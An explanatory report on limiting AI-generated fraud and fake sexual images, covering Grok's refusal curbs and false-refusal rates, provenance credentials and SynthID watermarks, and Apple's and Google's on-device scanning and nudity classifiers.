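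### Harmless when made, harmful when sent

Some outputs, such as CSAM and fake nudes of real people, do harm as soon as they exist. A developer can write a rule about the content itself, though the rule is sometimes hard to apply. With fraud and false news, however, the harm often comes from what someone does with an unremarkable file.

A man with a degenerative illness who clones his voice before he loses the ability to speak makes the same technical request as a fraudster who clones a stranger's voice. A voice service can ask the speaker to read aloud a sentence it has just chosen, which is decent evidence that the speaker is present and agrees. But the service still can't tell how the clone will be used. The fraudster wants it only to ask the stranger's relatives for money, but the ill man may also use his clone to ask his own relatives for money in the ordinary course of life.

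Letters are harder still. People routinely ask language models to write polite reminders about unpaid invoices. Whether such a reminder is fraudulent depends on whether the invoice exists and who sends the reminder, and neither fact is in the text. A model that writes these reminders will occasionally help a criminal, but refusing them all would make it useless to honest businesses.

The same goes for the pictures that people passed off as Ayodhya's new railway station. The pictures themselves were harmless. They became deceptive when somebody added the false claim, possibly long after the model generated them and without their maker's knowledge.

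A company can narrow this gap a little by monitoring accounts. A single invoice reminder reveals nothing, but an account that generates several hundred in the names of different firms might be committing fraud. The company can also mark pictures and recordings as AI-generated, so that recipients may at least learn their origin. Neither measure gives the model access to the message that is later sent, and encryption prevents the messaging service from providing it.

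Consent creates a similar problem for sexual images. The Reuters reporters said that their subjects had not agreed, which made refusal easy to justify, but most people who want to humiliate somebody have no reason to mention the lack of consent. A provider has to either assume consent when the user doesn't mention it or refuse whole categories of edits to photographs of real people. Although refusing whole categories would be a bad policy for letters, it looks reasonable for sexual images, where a mistake can do lasting damage and few people have an urgent legitimate need.

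Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide at what point a crime occurs. AI Forensics criticises wording for an EU directive on violence against women that would make a faked sexual image a crime only once someone made it accessible to a multitude of people. A picture that one pupil sends to a small chat might never meet that condition, and anyone outside the chat would struggle to prove how far it had spread.

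### Refused requests and watched prompts

None of the Grok studies counted innocent requests that Grok refused after the curbs, and the Reuters test included no innocent prompts for comparison. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama made no errors on the harmful requests in that test, but a system that refused every photo edit would have scored the same. The new rule on X certainly blocked some innocent requests. X said that nobody could prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in clothing such as bikinis, which rules out asking it to edit a holiday photograph of oneself in a bikini. The rule also depended more on the garment than on the purpose of the request. Conger and colleagues found that after the change Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

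False refusals matter more when harmful requests are rare. Take a hypothetical filter that catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of innocent ones. If half of all requests are harmful, about 99 percent of the requests it blocks are harmful. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, more than nine in ten blocked requests are innocent. A filter that works well during a scandal, when many people are misusing a chatbot, could therefore block mostly innocent requests at ordinary times. This would usually be only a nuisance, since innocent users can rephrase or use other software. The same error rate would be much harder to defend if each blocked request led to a suspended account or a report to the police.

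A company that checks prompts sees what people write, so it could report them to the police. Someone who pastes a friend's message into a chatbot to get help with a reply shows the company a conversation that encryption had kept from everyone else. AI Forensics wants EU countries to require monitoring and reporting by all providers of general-purpose AI models. That could expose people who make abusive images, and the warnings in offender forums suggest that it would deter others. Checks now used to refuse requests would also send their results to an authority. Scheffler and Mayer warn that a small change in code can turn a check on a phone that warns the user into one that reports them. This concern applies more strongly to chatbots, because the company already has the text on its servers.

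The list of forbidden content can also grow. X said it would apply further restrictions in places where such images are illegal, so it can evidently set Grok's filters country by country. This is sensible when the law protects people from fake nudes, but a government that outlaws mockery of its leaders could demand the same filtering. Users would have trouble noticing, because a refused request leaves no public trace. In the Reuters test, Grok's reply described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. Other failed attempts produced a generic error, no response or a picture of somebody else.

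### Where the users go

Generation-time controls do worst on the last of the three tests, ease of evasion, because a user refused by one service can try another. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from ISD, a British think tank that studies online harms, identified 181 websites that make nude images from photographs of real people. Together they had over 40 million unique visitors a month. Of the 163 that appeared to be accessible from Britain on 1 April, two checked whether users were adults. About half of the traffic to the ten largest came from direct visits and a quarter from ordinary searches, so search engines could make the sites harder for newcomers to find but would do little about regular visitors.

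Refusing may still prevent some harm. The technology for faking nudes had existed for years, but Grok's output rose fourteenfold in nine days when it became free, public and briefly fashionable on a network that people already had open. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudifying tools had never been so widely distributed or so easy to use. If convenience drew in that many people, a model that refuses should deter some of them by making the images harder to produce. It is more likely to deter a teenager acting on a whim than an offender who already has a model on a home computer.

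How many pictures X's curbs on Grok prevent is still unknown. To find out, researchers would need to know how many pictures people made on X, in Grok's app and on the nudify sites before and after the curbs. Grok published its pictures by default only on X.

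## What can a mark of origin tell the person who receives a file?

A mark of origin can give a recipient good evidence that a particular company's AI tool handled a picture or recording. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that no AI tool was involved, because many AI generators add no mark and ordinary handling destroys some of the marks that are added. Content Credentials, signed records of a file's origin and edits, are easy for anyone to check but are usually lost when the file is sent through WhatsApp. Watermarks, signals hidden in the pixels or sound, are much more durable, but the recipient usually has to ask the company that holds the detector to check for them.

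### How a Content Credential works

When somebody asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, OpenAI's software writes a record, called a manifest, that lists which tool made the picture and when. It then adds a hash, a short code computed from the image file. Unlike a perceptual hash, this code changes if any bit of the file does, as *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) explains.

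OpenAI signs the finished record with a private key that nobody else has. It also attaches a certificate, a statement from a certificate authority that the matching public key belongs to OpenAI.

The recipient's software uses the public key to confirm that the signature matches the record, and it looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. It also recomputes the picture's hash. If the result matches the hash in the record, nobody has changed the picture since OpenAI signed it. Anyone can run these checks because none of them requires a secret.

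A valid signature proves who signed the record, but not that the record is true or complete. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a claim of human authorship can be cryptographically valid even if an AI model generated the image. A camera could also sign an authentic photograph of a staged accident.

The strict hash detects tampering, but it can't distinguish tampering from routine processing. An app that recompresses the picture changes its bytes, so the check fails even if the difference is invisible. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't carry the record.

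### What WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage do

WhatsApp's ordinary photo mode removes most of a picture's metadata, the information stored in the file alongside the image. A Content Credential is part of that metadata, so it is unlikely to reach the recipient. A photo attached as a document keeps its metadata, according to *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020), a guide from Amnesty International's Citizen Evidence Lab. More recent privacy guides describe the same difference. But a photo sent as a document appears without a thumbnail, and few people would share a joke or a shocking news picture that way.

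There is less evidence for Signal and iMessage. Privacy guides report that Signal removes metadata from photos and iMessage leaves it in place, but they mainly cover details such as location. A credential verifies only if the image bytes also arrive unchanged, and no published test seems to show how often that happens on iMessage.

Apps have good reasons to strip metadata. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) mentions that social networks do it to save bandwidth and protect privacy. The location stored in a holiday photo, for example, can show strangers where a family is staying.

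Encryption doesn't prevent an app from keeping credentials, though. WhatsApp's servers can't read photos, so the app must shrink them on the sender's phone before it encrypts them. At that point the app still has the original file, so it could check the credential and then sign a new record for the smaller copy. The recipient would have to trust that the sender hadn't tampered with the app, but that is a much smaller problem than having no record.

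### A mark inside the picture

A watermark avoids the metadata problem because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder slightly alters the pixels of a finished picture. The decoder gives any picture a score, which is higher when the mark seems to be present.

Engineers train the encoder and decoder networks together. They give the decoder marked and unmarked pictures, many of them cropped, compressed or otherwise edited at random, and adjust both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes. They also limit how visibly the encoder may change a picture. A stronger mark is easier to detect but also easier to see, and a longer hidden message worsens that trade-off.

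Somebody then has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. Gowal and colleagues favour comparing the picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked. If k of those score at least as high, the result is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 999 comparison pictures, a picture that outscores all of them gets 1/1,000. Counting only results that low as detections keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.1 percent, provided the comparison pictures resemble the ones people submit. The system can also give no verdict when a score is ambiguous.

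Gowal and colleagues tested robustness by marking 10,000 photographs and applying 30 common edits, including compression, rotation and overlaid text. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, SynthID's decoder found the mark in 99.98 percent of photographs when the strength of each edit was random, and in 99.72 percent when every edit was at its most severe. The next best system's rates were 90.62 and 83.37 percent, respectively. SynthID's lowest rate was about 98 percent, on severe combinations of edits.

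Google ran this test itself, on a version it offers to partner companies, and covered everyday edits rather than deliberate attacks. Compression is probably the main change WhatsApp makes to a photo, so the results are encouraging for chats, though they aren't quite the right measurement. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), all four of whom work for Tencent, the company behind the chat app WeChat, argue for testing marks along the route that files really take. They define a mark's durability as the share of files with a readable mark before that journey that still have one after it. No such figure seems to exist for SynthID on WhatsApp.

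### From a watermark back to a record

A watermark can hold very little information. The partner version of SynthID can hide 136 bits, or about 17 letters of plain text. That is enough for a reference number but far too little for a signed history of edits.

*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a scheme, credited to Collomosse and Parsons, for recovering a lost credential using a number stored in the image's watermark. Software reads the number and looks it up in a shared ledger, which gives the address of the full signed record. Since somebody could copy a watermark onto a different picture, the record also contains a visual fingerprint of the original. The software accepts the record only if the received picture matches that fingerprint.

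Reading a number from a mark is harder than detecting the mark. In Google's test, the decoder got 99.59 percent of bits right after edits of random strength. If the errors were independent, it would get all 136 bits right in only about 57 percent of pictures. Errors probably cluster in badly damaged pictures, so the real share should be higher, but designers still have to use some of the bits for error correction.

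A lookup could restore a credential that WhatsApp had stripped, but somebody would have to store the records, and whoever runs the store may see which pictures people look up. Public fingerprints also leak information, because outsiders could use them to discover that two images share a history. *Soft Redaction* proposes a cryptographic proof that the fingerprints match, so nobody has to publish them.

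### Few files carry credentials, and many services ignore them

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running survey by a standards body for the news media, found credentials in 15 of 6,845 web images by July 2026, or 0.22 percent. Thirteen were valid. Of the other two, one picture had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website, and most of the rest came from news outlets. The figure may not reflect what people send to each other, but it shows how rare credentials still are outside the companies that promote them.

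Watermarks are more common, at least on AI output. Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple joined Google and OpenAI in the autumn with iOS 27.2, which adds SynthID to pictures from its Image Playground app and to some photos that people edit with AI (Chawake, 2026, *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*). Many other image generators still lack an adequate watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38 percent had one.

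Even when a mark reaches a service intact, the service may not look for it. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested how social networks label AI-made posts, and IPTC summarised the results. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. LinkedIn also recognised Google's output but not Meta's, while Pinterest recognised Meta's but not Google's. Instagram identified some of Meta's AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

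The networks missed marks because companies record AI origin in different ways. Meta uses an older metadata field, while OpenAI and Google use Content Credentials but follow different versions of the standard. If networks that can read every file on their own servers miss marks for this reason, encryption can't be the only reason private chats lack labels.

### Valid credentials that mislead

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using a mathematical model of the exchange of messages to search for flaws. They concluded that the standard did not yet provide the guarantees needed for reliable use. Someone could alter a file's apparent signing time, some changes to a file went undetected, and different checking programs gave inconsistent verdicts on the same material. C2PA's conformance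 programme certified products without a technical review.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* also reports that approved checkers accepted signatures from keys known to be compromised. A certificate's owner can revoke it, much as a bank cancels a stolen card, but the standard makes checking for revocation optional because an online check can reveal which files a person is examining. After Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025, neither of the approved checkers tested in a 2026 companion article with the same title reported the revocation.

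These findings concern version 2.2 of the standard. C2PA released version 2.3 in February 2026, and Golaszewski and colleagues say that the new version and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone incorporate some of their proposals. The report is therefore best read as a warning about older files and software, and an unknown share of current ones.

Another weakness is that the two kinds of mark can contradict each other when a file carries both. The standard doesn't require a signer to disclose that AI made a picture, so a valid credential can describe an ordinary edit while the watermark in the same picture indicates AI. Nemecek and colleagues tested whether software could catch such contradictions. They generated 500 images and made four versions of each to cover the possible combinations of credential and watermark. They added 1,500 contradictory images that they had compressed, cropped or put through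 a simulated screenshot. A program that compared the two marks sorted all 3,500 images correctly.

The perfect score came from a controlled test of one image generator and one watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal, so it may not hold for SynthID or for pictures from real chats. More importantly, neither check alone would have detected a problem, so an app that displays only credentials could show a recipient a reassuring history for an AI-made picture.

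### Who looks for the mark on the recipient's side

Since the messaging service can't read the file, either software on the recipient's phone has to find the mark or the recipient has to send the file to somebody who can. Several tools now offer one or the other:

| Tool | What it looks for | What the recipient does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Messages on Android | Content Credentials | Holds down the message, taps Info and scrolls to "How this was made" | Files that have lost their credentials |
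| Google Photos app | Content Credentials | Opens the photo's details in the app | The same; also unavailable on the web version |
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Signs in and uploads an image, video or audio file | Output from all other generators |
| Gemini app and Chrome | SynthID marks | Submits the file and asks about it | The same |
| OpenAI's checking page | OpenAI's credentials and SynthID marks | Uploads an image, audio file or PDF | Other companies' output; video |

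Google Messages is the most interesting of these because it is a chat app. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) describes a history that can show whether a file came from a camera and whether someone edited it with AI. When the history is unclear, the app displays a message that the file "may have been edited by AI tools". But the user has to open a menu to see any of this, and someone who already believes a picture has little reason to look.

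The same problem affects the upload sites. By May 2026, according to Rijo, people had used the SynthID check in the Gemini app 50 million times. That is one check for every 2,000 images and videos that Google had marked, and many of the checks must have been on files with no mark. Google now reports a million checks a day, which is still a tiny share of the files people receive.

Uploading also sends a private file outside the encrypted chat. Google's site deletes the file after giving a result but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. OpenAI says it doesn't store files submitted for checking unless the law requires it. Uploading may be acceptable for a suspicious news photo, but a girl who receives a faked nude of herself has good reason not to send it to anyone else.

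Google could avoid the upload by putting its watermark detector on every phone. Gowal and colleagues explain that this is risky because watermarks become much easier to defeat once outsiders have a copy of the detector. Credentials don't have this drawback, since the ability to check a signature doesn't help anyone forge one. Phones can therefore check credentials more safely than watermarks, but WhatsApp is more likely to have removed the credentials.

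Voice messages and text are harder to check than pictures. OpenAI recommends audio clips of 10 to 60 seconds, so a short voice note may give no result. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names ElevenLabs, a maker of synthetic voices, as a SynthID partner, but Google's portal didn't yet list the company in October.

OpenAI has begun to watermark ChatGPT's text answers in the EU by slightly changing how the model picks among possible words. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, its detector found the mark in 69 percent of Spanish passages but only 42.2 percent of Romanian ones. OpenAI has since strengthened the signal in languages where detection was weaker. It reserves the detector for researchers and similar institutions, so ordinary recipients can't use it.

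### What a missing mark is worth

Both companies warn that a clean result doesn't prove a file is free of AI. An illustrative calculation shows how little it may prove.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are AI-made, that 60 of those 100 come from generators that add marks, and that 80 percent of those marks survive. Then 48 AI images have a readable mark and 52 do not. If there are no false detections, the 900 other images also appear unmarked, so 52 of the 952 unmarked images are AI-made. An unmarked image therefore still has about a 5.5 percent chance of being AI-made, compared with 10 percent before checking.

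How much a missing mark reveals depends on how common marking is. If only 10 of the 100 AI images came from generators that add marks, an unmarked image would have a 9.3 percent chance of being AI-made, so the check would have achieved almost nothing. If 95 percent of AI images came from such generators and 95 percent of the marks survived, the chance would fall to about 1.1 percent. But these figures are averages over all AI images, most of which are harmless. They are most misleading for fraudulent images, because a fraudster can choose a generator that adds no mark.

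Another approach is to mark genuine photographs. Apple's Reference Image feature lets owners of an iPhone 18 Pro prove that a photo came from the phone's camera and is unedited (MacRumors, *Apple Details How Reference Image Proves a Photo is Real*, 2026). This is useful when one picture is in dispute, as in a court case or a newsroom, but it doesn't make photos without the mark suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people could treat a missing credential as a warning only if everything, real or synthetic, carried one. Until then, doing so would mostly cast doubt on people with older or cheaper phones.

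### False marks, names and removal

Outright false detections appear to be rare, but Google hasn't published a rate for its public detector. At the 0.1 percent false-positive rate used in its benchmark, the detector would flag about one of the 900 non-AI images in the example along with the 48 marked ones, so 98 percent of its hits would be right. If only 1.1 percent of images were AI-made, as in the donated Indian groups, that share would fall to about 84 percent. That is accurate enough for a family argument, but a criminal accusation shouldn't rest on it.

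Correct detections may cause more confusion than false ones. If someone uses an AI tool to remove a litter bin from a genuine photo of a flood, the edited photo may carry an AI watermark, and a recipient who finds it could conclude that the flood never happened. OpenAI cautions that its marks don't show how much of a file AI generated or changed. They also don't show whether a caption is accurate, so an old photograph of a real riot, presented as today's news, would pass every check.

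People can also forge marks, which *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists among the known weaknesses of watermarks. Someone could add a forged mark to real evidence, such as a video of police violence, to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues suggest comparing a file with stored fingerprints of a generator's output. This makes forgery harder, but it requires the company to keep a database of what its users have made.

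That database could turn a system for identifying tools into one for identifying people, and so could the watermark itself. A 33-bit number is enough to give everyone on Earth a different code, and the partner version of SynthID has room for 136 bits. OpenAI says that its marks contain no details about the user, organisation or prompt, but its documentation shows that its developer interface can return the model and the time of generation to the second. If the company's logs went back far enough, investigators could probably use that time to narrow down who had made a picture.

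The victims in Almendralejo might have welcomed a mark that could be traced to the person who made a file, but so might a government looking for whoever made a cartoon of its president. The technology is the same in both cases, so protection depends on what companies choose to put in the mark, how long they keep their logs and what courts can demand from them, none of which a recipient can inspect.

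Marks resist evasion poorly. Credentials disappear through ordinary handling, and Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. Marks are therefore more useful against careless deception than determined deception. For example, a mark could have identified the AI-generated pictures that circulated as Ayodhya's new railway station, since the people who forwarded them probably neither knew that AI had made them nor wanted to hide it.

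### The marking duty in EU law

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that they were artificially generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and providers whose systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply.

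Google, OpenAI and several other companies have signed a code of practice that sets out how to meet the duty. According to OpenAI, the code doesn't require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. The exemption is sensible because short passages don't contain enough word choices for reliable detection. But it also covers most of what people type in a chat, including a typical message from a fraudster posing as someone's daughter with a new phone number.

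The marking duty falls on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't require messaging apps to preserve a mark or show it to the recipient. WhatsApp has begun to introduce an AI label, but only for channels, its broadcast feature, where an administrator has to add it, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (2026).

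## How does detection on a phone work, and who learns the result?

A phone can check a picture just before encrypting and sending it, or just after receiving and decrypting it. Some checks compare the picture with a list of known harmful images. Others use a classifier, a machine-learning model that judges pictures nobody has reviewed. Apple designed an elaborate list-matching system in 2021 and then abandoned it. Apple and Google now run classifiers on phones, and the results normally stay on the device.

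A check on the sender's phone can stop a picture before any copy exists elsewhere. Most proposals put the check there, according to Lawfare, because an app can refuse to send anything until the check has finished. The check could be slow on the cheaper phones that most of the world uses. A check on the recipient's phone can't prevent delivery, but it works even if the sender's phone checks nothing. It often protects the person who controls the phone, who then has a reason to leave the check on.

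Software that can read messages at these two moments could also examine backups, or private notes that the owner never meant to send, as Abelson, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021).

### Matching a picture against a list

A perceptual hash must change little when a picture is slightly altered, such as by recompression, but differ clearly between different pictures. Chen, Gan and Yu (2024), in *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia*, call these properties robustness and discrimination, and note that increasing one usually reduces the other.

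One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares. It writes a 1 for every square brighter than the average and a 0 for every other square, which gives a hash of 64 digits. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their hashes differ, and this count is called the distance. A recompressed copy might differ from the original in two or three positions, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. The designer picks a threshold, such as 8, and the software treats any distance up to that number as a match.

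Raising the threshold catches more heavily altered copies but also produces more accidental matches. If the hash digits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, about one comparison in 3.6 billion would match by accident at a threshold of 8, and about one in 26,000 at a threshold of 16. The phone compares each picture with the whole list, so at a threshold of 16, a list of a million hashes would produce accidental matches for practically every innocent picture. Real pictures resemble one another more than this calculation assumes, so a working system needs a more discriminating hash than this one.

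To compile the list, technology companies rely on organisations with legal permission to keep CSAM, which is a crime to possess in many countries. These organisations include the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The company never needs the pictures. As Abelson and colleagues describe the process, it supplies the hashing software, the organisation runs it on its collection and returns the hashes, and the company sends these to phones in an ordinary software update.

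### Apple's 2021 design

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would search for known CSAM in photos uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. The system would not have examined messages, or any photos on phones with iCloud Photos switched off. But it was the first concrete design for client-side scanning, and an app could apply the same method to a picture before sending it in a chat.

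Apple (2021) planned to list a hash only if at least two child-safety organisations, working under different governments, had submitted it. No single government could then add an image through an organisation it controlled. Apple would encrypt the list so that users couldn't read it, and build it into the operating system, which is the same worldwide. It would also publish a short code computed from each version of the list, so that users could confirm that their phones held the official one.

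When somebody uploaded a photo, the phone would compute its NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash. NeuralHash is meant to give a photo and its slightly altered copies the same code, so only identical codes count as a match. The phone would compare this code with the encrypted list through private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that produces an answer the phone can't read. If the phone could read the answer, people could use their phones to find out which pictures were on the list.

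The phone would then put the encrypted answer, the hash and a small copy of the photo into what Apple called a safety voucher, and upload the voucher with the photo. Every photo would get one, whether it matched or not. Apple's servers could not open any vouchers until an account had passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches.

This part of the design relies on threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret, such as a decryption key, into many shares. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret with a thousand shares and a threshold of ten. Any ten shares recover the secret, but nine reveal nothing about it. The standard method hides the secret in a curve. With a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line, the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on the line. Two points determine the line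 and therefore the secret, but a line through only one point could cross the axis at any height. With a threshold of 30, it takes 30 points to determine the curve.

Even an account's number of matches could be sensitive, so the phone would sometimes replace a real voucher with a fake one that contained only noise. Below the threshold, Apple's servers couldn't tell the fakes from real matches, so they couldn't count the real ones.

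Once an account passed the threshold, the servers could open its matching vouchers, but not the others, and see the small copies of the photos inside. A second, independent hash would then be used to check those copies. If they matched again, an Apple reviewer would look at them and, if they were CSAM, disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. Apple chose the threshold so that, by its own estimate, the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion.

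The cryptography would have protected innocent photos well, but it couldn't guarantee what went on the list or what the reviewers would report. To address this, Apple offered outside audits and promised to refuse any request to add other material. Abelson and colleagues thought this inadequate because Australia, Britain and the EU already had laws that could force a company to change what its scanner looked for. They also argued that mobile operating systems are too opaque for outsiders to verify easily what a scanner targets.

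Apple paused the plan and dropped it in December 2022. In August 2023 the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, urged the company to revive it, and Apple (2023) explained its refusal in a letter. The company argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to demands to scan for other content, including in encrypted messaging systems. It added that scanning on other platforms had caught innocent people who had only shared normal pictures of their babies.

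The objection about babies seems weak against Apple's own design. The hash of a parent's new photo would not be on the list, so the photo could match only by accident, and an account would need about 30 such matches before anyone saw a picture. The worry about other content is much harder to dismiss. Apple answered it in 2021 with audits and a promise, but two years later the company itself asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity.

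### Classifiers that judge unseen pictures

Apple told the campaigners that it had instead deepened its commitment to Communication Safety, which relies on a classifier. To build a classifier, engineers train a model on many examples of what they want to detect and what they don't. The model gives each new picture a score, and the engineers decide how high the score must be to trigger a response. The phone needs no list of forbidden images, and the model can recognise newly created ones. But a phone has less computing power than a server, and it can't compare messages across millions of accounts as a spam filter does.

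Apple and Google now offer several of these systems:

| Feature | What it looks for | Who gets it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Communication Safety | Nudity, gore and violence in photos and videos | Under-18s with a child account, by default | The phone blurs the picture, warns the child and offers help |
| Apple's Sensitive Content Warning | The same | Adults who turn it on | The phone blurs the picture and warns the user |
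| Google Messages' sensitive content warnings | Nudity in photos and videos | Under-18s by default; adults who turn it on | The phone blurs the picture and warns the user |
| Google's Scam Detection for calls | Conversations that resemble a scam | Pixel owners who turn it on | The phone alerts the user with a sound, a vibration and a notification |

None of these features automatically sends its results to Apple or Google. Detection of gore and violence is new this autumn, with iOS 27. Apple (2026) announced that the phone would "intervene to block" such content, but its support page describes a milder response, in which the phone blurs the picture and a teenager can still open it after several warnings.

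Google's nudity warnings work similarly. Software called SafetyCore runs the classifier on the phone, but only when an app requests it. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* points to public logs that outsiders can use to check the company's claims about the software. Teenagers who manage their own accounts can turn the warnings off, but only a parent can turn them off for a supervised child. Google acknowledges that the classifier sometimes flags innocent pictures and misses nude ones.

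The biggest gap is that these protections mostly work in the companies' own apps. In June 2026 the UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* said that existing nudity detection didn't cover the camera or third-party messaging services. Apple lists slightly wider coverage, which includes when a child picks a photo to share in some third-party apps. Developers can also add the check to their own apps with Apple's SensitiveContentAnalysis tool, but they have to choose to do so. The faked pictures in Almendralejo circulated in WhatsApp groups, where a check built only into iMessage or Google Messages would not have detected them.

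Scam Detection is one of the few safeguards that can act during an unrecorded phone call. On the Pixel 9 and later phones, a small AI model called Gemini Nano analyses the conversation as it happens. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* reports that Gemini Nano performed better than other models in the company's tests. The phone doesn't store the audio or send it anywhere. It beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards to let the other person know the feature is on. Google's *Use Scam Detection* lists the feature as available in the United States and 11 other countries. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the feature never examines calls with the user's contacts, and a related feature for written messages has reached more than 20 countries.

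Scam Detection checks for behavior typical of fraudsters, so it doesn't need to determine whether the caller's voice is real. A fraudster who has cloned a grandson's voice, for example, still has to ask for money. The call feature currently works only on Google's own phones.

### What happens after a detection

Suppose a 12-year-old receives a picture of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* from a classmate for their art project, and the phone's classifier flags it as nudity. How much this mistake matters depends almost entirely on what the phone does next.

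**The phone warns only the user.** A child can dismiss a mistaken warning in a few seconds, so critics are more likely to complain that warnings are too weak. Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users* shows that a supervised child who tries to send a nude picture in Google Messages can swipe past the warning and send it. A warning can help people who would rather not see a picture, or who are about to send one on impulse, but it won't stop somebody who wants to hurt a classmate. Frequent false alarms also make people switch the feature off. Tom's Guide's *iOS 27’s safety filter was ruining my FaceTime calls* reports a high rate of false alarms and explains how to disable the warnings.

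Abelson and colleagues maintain that their objections to client-side scanning hold whoever learns the result, even if only the user does. This is partly right, because any such system puts software on the phone that examines private content, and a small change in code could make it report what it finds. But many of the dangers they describe, such as mass surveillance by the police, arise only if someone other than the user receives the result. They themselves distinguish scanning from antivirus software, which protects the user, and an optional nudity warning seems much closer to antivirus software than to a wiretap.

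**The content is blocked.** If the phone blocks the painting, nobody else finds out about the mistake, but the child can't correct it. A block works better than a warning against people who would ignore the warning, but it also gives the phone's software control over what two people may show each other. In September 2026, in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the British minister promised legislation on device-level protections for children and praised progress towards "blocking – not blurring". The government wants users to have to prove their age to lift such blocks, so the policy would affect adults too.

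Blocking is especially awkward when it relies on a list, because the sender learns that the picture matched. Apple's 2021 design included elaborate measures to hide this.

**The phone tells a parent.** Apple originally planned this for children under 13 whose parents had opted in. The phone would warn the child twice, the second time explaining that going ahead would notify the parents. The notification would not include the picture. Apple argued that false alarms would do little harm, because the parents could look at the child's phone and see that the picture was innocent. This would probably work if the false alarm were about the Botticelli.

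Notifying parents can endanger a child in an unsafe home, even when the detector is right. Abelson and colleagues point out that most threats to children come from people they know, including their families, and that some gay children need privacy at home. Apple removed the parental notification before launch because of concerns about how abusive caregivers might respond, according to iDrop News' *Apple Unveils New Child Safety Features in iOS 27*.

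Part of the idea has since returned in another form. If the parents have set a Screen Time passcode, one of them must now enter it before a child under 13 can view a flagged picture. The phone sends the parents no message, so a child who doesn't want to see the picture can keep quiet about it.

**The provider or the police are told.** If the phone automatically reported the Botticelli painting, a stranger at the company might open a child's message because of a false alarm. A similar mistake by a CSAM detector could expose an adult to a criminal investigation. Lawfare distinguishes between alerts to the provider, which can close the account, and alerts sent straight to the police, which could start an investigation. The law would therefore have to specify when the phone may alert the police and what they may do with the alert. In the United States, a government-mandated scan would also raise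 questions under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches.

Abelson and colleagues go further and argue that governments should treat such scanning as wiretapping, because it searches everyone's private content without suspicion. They also expect it to generate more reports than anyone could handle carefully. Still, reporting has an advantage over the other responses, because it can lead the police to a person who trades in CSAM and perhaps to a child who needs help. Such a person will ignore a warning and may look for a way around a block.

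A detection can also reach the police if the recipient chooses to report it. Since iOS 27, a child who receives nudity in iMessage or a FaceTime video call can report the sender to Apple from the warning screen. The picture then goes to Apple, which may pass the report to the police. The same classifier runs on every child's phone regardless, but the child decides whether the result leaves the phone. This removes most of the objection to searching people without their agreement. But the system does nothing about a picture that both sender and recipient are happy to exchange, or that the child is afraid to report.

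### What changes when AI made the picture

A list can't contain a picture that a model generated this morning. Somebody must first report the picture, a reviewer must assess it, an organisation must add its hash to the list, and the new list must reach people's phones. In Apple's design, the list changed only with updates to the operating system, so the last step alone could have taken weeks. By then everyone in a class chat would have seen a faked nude of a classmate. Apple's system also wouldn't have flagged anyone who stored only one such picture, even if it was on the list, because one match was below the threshold.

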